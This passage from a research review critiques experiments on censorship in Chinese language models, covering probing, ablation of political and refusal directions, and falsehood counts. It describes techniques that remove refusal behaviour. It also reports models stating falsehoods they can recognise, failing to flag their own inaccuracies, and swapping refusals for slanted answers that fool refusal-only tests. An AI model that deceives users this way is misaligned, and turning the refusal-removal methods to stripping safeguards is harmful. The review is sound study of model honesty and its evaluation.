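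The models could distinguish criticism from organizing, yet they refused some requests that involved only criticism. Similarly, models sometimes refuse requests they represent as harmless. In both cases, they refuse more than their own distinctions would justify. Liu and colleagues also found that the models deflected more and refused less in Chinese, so counting only refusals would understate the censorship in Chinese.

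### A probe that also detects food

Frank first tested whether the models represent political sensitivity at all. For each model, Frank trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each of 48 prompts, half about censored topics and half about comparable topics unrelated to the Chinese government. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested in all nine models.

The same kind of probe was also 100% accurate at telling food from technology in Qwen3-8B, and geography from music. It even reached 100% from the third layer onward when Frank assigned the political labels at random. The arithmetic explains why. A linear probe on this model has 4,096 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and it has to satisfy only 48 equations,

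w·hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 48

where hᵢ is the activation for prompt i and yᵢ is its label. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any labels whatever. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts therefore says nothing about whether a model has a representation of political sensitivity.

Frank ran a more informative test by training the probe on five of the six censored topics, which include Tibet and Hong Kong, and testing it on the sixth. Across eight models, average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100%. In a similar test on held-out prompts, shuffled labels gave about 50% accuracy, so the probes had learned something the topics share.

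Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. This made little difference for most of the models, but in GLM-4-9B, accuracy averaged over the middle and later layers was 78.8%, compared with 94.8% at the best layer.

The shared property may also be broader than sensitivity. The comparison prompts concerned other subjects, so a probe that detected only Chinese politics could pass the test. Pairing the sensitive questions with uncontroversial ones about Chinese politics would help to distinguish sensitivity from topic.

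The same doubt applies to Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that almost never refused a political question, although probes could identify those questions from its activations. Frank takes this as a clear case of a model detecting such questions without having learned any special response to them. But any competent model should distinguish questions about Chinese politics from other questions, so the result doesn't show that Yi represents the political ones as sensitive.

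### Removing the political direction

Frank then used the same sensitive and comparison prompts to compute a political direction by difference of means, and removed it from four models. Because this direction contrasts the subjects of the questions, it corresponds to the harmfulness direction rather than the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues selected for its effect on the output.

According to Frank, removing the political direction produced accurate answers in three of the four models: GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. Human reviewers classified 32 answers from this group of models under each condition:

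| Direction removed | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| Political | 53.1% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| Safety (harmful versus harmless requests) | 43.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% |

The models answered accurately only slightly more often after the edit than before it, 53.1% of the time versus 46.9%, a difference of two answers out of 32. If we also count partly factual answers, removing the safety direction helped slightly more than removing the political one. The panel's results therefore give little reason to think that the political direction was keeping these models from answering accurately. Two of them, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini, recited little propaganda even before the edit.

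Removing the political direction eliminated the three models' refusals, but each had refused only two to five of the 48 sensitive prompts (4% to 10%). As controls, Frank also removed directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the largest change from any control was 4.2 percentage points, which equals the model's original refusal rate.

The edit made the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, invent history. It wrote about Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and about Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event and another 20% gave the wrong date. Frank's headline figure of 72% combines these errors with answers that lost the topic. Only 1% of the answers were accurate.

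Frank proposes that the political direction in Qwen3-8B also carries facts about the topic, such as that the Tiananmen protests happened in China in 1989 and involved students. Removing the direction would then remove those facts along with the signal that triggers censorship. In the other three models, Frank argues, the direction works more like a flag that can be removed without damaging the facts.

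The strength of the edit may also have contributed. Frank used the formula

h' = h − α(h·v)v

with α between 2 and 20 in Qwen3-8B. Setting α to 1 removes the direction exactly, but at α = 8, the strength that eliminated refusals, the component along v becomes −7 times what it was. With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the activation becomes (−21, 4). An edit this strong pushes the model a long way past neutral, towards the comparison topics, and a model in that state might well describe a famous event from somewhere else.

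Either way, the edit in Qwen3-8B fails the requirement that changing the output should leave the judgment intact. The model stopped refusing but didn't give true answers instead. This doesn't rule out a separate reporting stage, because the edit acted on the representation of the topic, which any such stage would have to use.

### From the topic to the refusal

Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), searched for the attention heads that turn a detected topic into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate is a head in layer 17 that attends to the sensitive words in the question. It contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal at the output, but switching it off weakened the push from five of the six later heads tested. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B have a similar arrangement at other locations.

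No single head controls the refusals, though. Human raters found that Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests with no heads switched off, 32 without the candidate head, and 8 without ten heads spread over several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30.

Frank also steered Qwen3-8B along its political direction. Subtracting enough of it cut refusals of questions about Tiananmen from 100% to 0%, but this result rests on eight questions because the model consistently refused no other topic. The experiments show a signal that controls whether the model refuses. The truth of the new replies matters more for honesty, but the evidence on it is thin. Other language models sorted the replies into categories such as evasive and factual, and Frank treats those labels as exploratory.

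### Do political and safety refusals use the same machinery?

If one mechanism handled both censorship and safety, the political direction might coincide with the safety direction. Frank estimated the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Its cosine with the political direction was about 0.05 in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi models, so the two are nearly perpendicular there. In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B it was 0.93 in the early layers, which would mean that the model represents political sensitivity and harm in almost the same way.

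The 0.93 depends on the prompts, however. When Frank used a broader set of political questions, the cosine at the same depth fell to 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Even with the original prompts, the two directions were unrelated in GLM's later layers. Small samples also caused errors. The cosine in Yi-1.5-9B was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs.

Perpendicular directions suggest that a model represents politics and harm separately, as one would expect of different subjects. But the directions don't show whether both subjects trigger the same refusal mechanism. Political sensitivity could be one more trigger for the shared mechanism that Joad and colleagues' results suggest.

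Removing the safety direction and counting political refusals would test whether political censorship depends on that direction. Frank writes that the removal ends political censorship in Qwen3-8B, and takes this as a sign that the two interact at a later stage. The classified answers don't support so strong a claim, because of 48 answers after the removal, 35% were still refusals, 23% were evasive, 13% were partly factual and none was fully accurate.

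### Fewer refusals and more slant

Frank also compared successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (purely the official line), leaving out refusals:

| Model | Release | Refused | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
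| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from 25% to 0% between the last two model generations, while the answers became slightly more slanted. On matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio, every model scored about 1. Frank concludes that a safety test that counts only refusals would pass the newest models even though they censor the most.

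The practical point holds up, but the trend is weaker than it sounds. The drop from 25% to 0% is a change of four questions, and refusals had risen from one question to four in the generation before. If the judge scored all 12 of Qwen3-8B's answers, the rise from 4.83 to 5.00 is two points out of a possible 60. Nobody has checked the scores against human ratings, and on a related task a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers Gemini classified as evasive.

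Frank's screen of other models shows how misleading small samples can be. With eight questions, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than Western ones, but with 32 questions the gap was 9 points. Larger Qwen models don't follow the trend either. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), Qwen3.5-397B refused 19.0% of questions, while Qwen3-32B, from the previous generation, refused 6.4%.

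The absence of refusals doesn't show that a model is honest, since a developer can replace them with slanted answers. But these are different models with different training, so the comparison can't show whether refusals and slanted answers come from one internal mechanism or two. A single mechanism that detects a forbidden topic and then triggers either a refusal or a slanted answer would produce the same table.

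### Removing refusal and counting the falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they removed the refusal direction and counted refusals and falsehoods separately on the same questions. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, such as Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and the Dalai Lama. They asked Qwen3-32B each question five times and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these for tuning and 90 for testing.

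The facts used to check each response came from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that doesn't censor these subjects. Gemini 3 Flash gave each response an honesty score from 0 to 100 and recorded whether it contradicted any of the facts. A response counted as a refusal only if it gave no information about the subject, so deflections without any content also counted.

Qwen3-32B had an honesty score of 42.8 and contradicted at least one fact in 36.6% of its responses. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 17.2 and contradicted at least one fact in 45.4%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0, but it had an advantage because the facts came from its own answers.

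Several general approaches made the models more truthful, including changing the prompt format, putting example questions and answers before the prompt, and training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the prompt with ordinary chat that was not about honesty also helped, and suggest that such methods mainly disrupt the censorship. No method eliminated the falsehoods.

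To remove the refusal direction, they used versions of the two models that other developers had already edited. They also steered each model along a truth direction taken from instructions to be accurate or inaccurate. In the table, the last column divides the falsehood rate by the share of responses that were not refusals:

| Model and change | Refusals | Responses with a falsehood | Falsehood rate among non-refusals |
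|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, unchanged | 6.4% | 36.6% | 39% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.8% | 23.4% | 24% |
| Steered towards truth | 2.2% | 24.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, unchanged | 17.6% | 45.4% | 55% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.6% | 57.8% | 58% |
| Steered towards truth | 9.7% | 46.4% | 51% |
| Told to be a neutral encyclopedia | 35.4% | 36.2% | 56% |

Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in both models, but falsehoods fell in the larger model and rose in the smaller one. In the smaller model, refusals fell by 17.0 percentage points and responses containing a falsehood rose by 12.4. If nothing else changed, about 73% of the responses that replaced refusals contained a falsehood.

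In the smaller model, the falsehood rate among non-refusals barely moved, from 55% before the edit to 58% after it. A system prompt telling the model to act as a neutral encyclopedia doubled its refusals, but the falsehood rate was still 56%. Refusals ranged from under 1% to over 35% of responses while the answers remained about equally unreliable, as we would expect if one step determines whether the model answers and another determines what it says.

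Qwen3-32B looks more like a model in which refusals and falsehoods share a step, because removing the refusal direction also lowered the falsehood rate among its answers, from 39% to 24%. Casademunt and colleagues had suggested in advance that removing the direction might make the model treat every question as harmless. If the model states falsehoods only about subjects it treats as dangerous, the falsehoods should then decline along with the refusals.

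Some of the improvement may come from retraining. The developers who edited the models also retrained them lightly to repair any damage, and Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat data alone could make a censored model more truthful.

The choice of questions may also explain some of the difference between the two models. The researchers picked questions that the larger model tended to get wrong, so an edit that merely changed which questions it got wrong would lower its falsehood rate. They did not select questions this way for the smaller model. Truth steering, like removing the refusal direction, clearly reduced falsehoods in the larger model but not in the smaller one, which suggests that the difference comes from the models or the questions and not from the direction. Editing both models without the repair, and testing them on questions chosen with a third model,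 would help to separate these explanations.

### Questions that the model always refuses

The test set also limits what the experiment can show about refusal. The researchers scored a false answer 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100, and kept the questions with the lowest averages. A question that Qwen3-32B refused all five times averages 50, so it was less likely to be kept than one it answered falsely three times and correctly twice, which averages 40.

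They deliberately chose questions that the model sometimes answers truthfully. They expected that on questions it always refuses, removing the refusal direction would easily beat the other methods and largely eliminate the censorship, but they didn't test this. The refusal direction might therefore look much more important on a different set of questions.

Their expectation assumes that the model would tell the truth once it stopped refusing. Results from the smaller model cast some doubt on this, since most of its former refusals seem to have become responses containing a falsehood, although these questions had still been selected for falsehoods. In Frank's experiments, Qwen3-8B refused every question about Tiananmen, then invented events when Frank removed the political direction, though that edit was different from the standard removal and much cruder. Running the standard removal on questions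 the model always refuses, with human reviewers checking the answers, would show whether refusals usually give way to true answers or to another form of censorship.

### Which answer is the belief?

Censorship also complicates the working definition of belief, which relies on a model's consistent answers to neutral questions. If a censored model always answers neutral questions with the official account, then by this definition it believes that account. Its answers would count as inaccurate rather than dishonest, and a prompt that got it to state the facts would count as making it lie.

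Casademunt and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the models encode facts they deny or refuse to state. They gave each model ten attempts at every question and counted the facts it stated more often than it contradicted. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking stated 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after. The training data did not concern the censored subjects, so the model must have learned the facts earlier.

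The models could also often recognize their own falsehoods. When the researchers asked a model whether its own response was accurate, presenting it as another model's, Qwen3-32B reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3% and the smaller model 83.2%. GPT-4.1 mini reached 91.8% and 96.3% on the same responses. A model might recognize falsehoods partly from the style of official statements, without recalling the facts they contradict, but it couldn't do so if it accepted the official account.

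The probes add less evidence that the models represent the truth about censored subjects than Casademunt and colleagues suggest. They trained the probes on true statements, each preceded by an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. On the censored responses, the probes had a balanced accuracy of 71.3% in the larger model and 82.7% in the smaller one. But on the TruthfulQA benchmark, their AUROCs were only 0.606 and 0.527, so they hardly distinguished true answers from false ones. The probes may respond to evasive or slanted writing rather than to falsehood.

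The researchers also asked each model directly whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. Balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% for the larger model and to 34.4%, below chance, for the smaller one. The smaller model reported a problem in 20.5% of its untruthful responses and 51.6% of its truthful ones, although it had flagged 95.5% of the same untruthful responses when it took them for another model's work.
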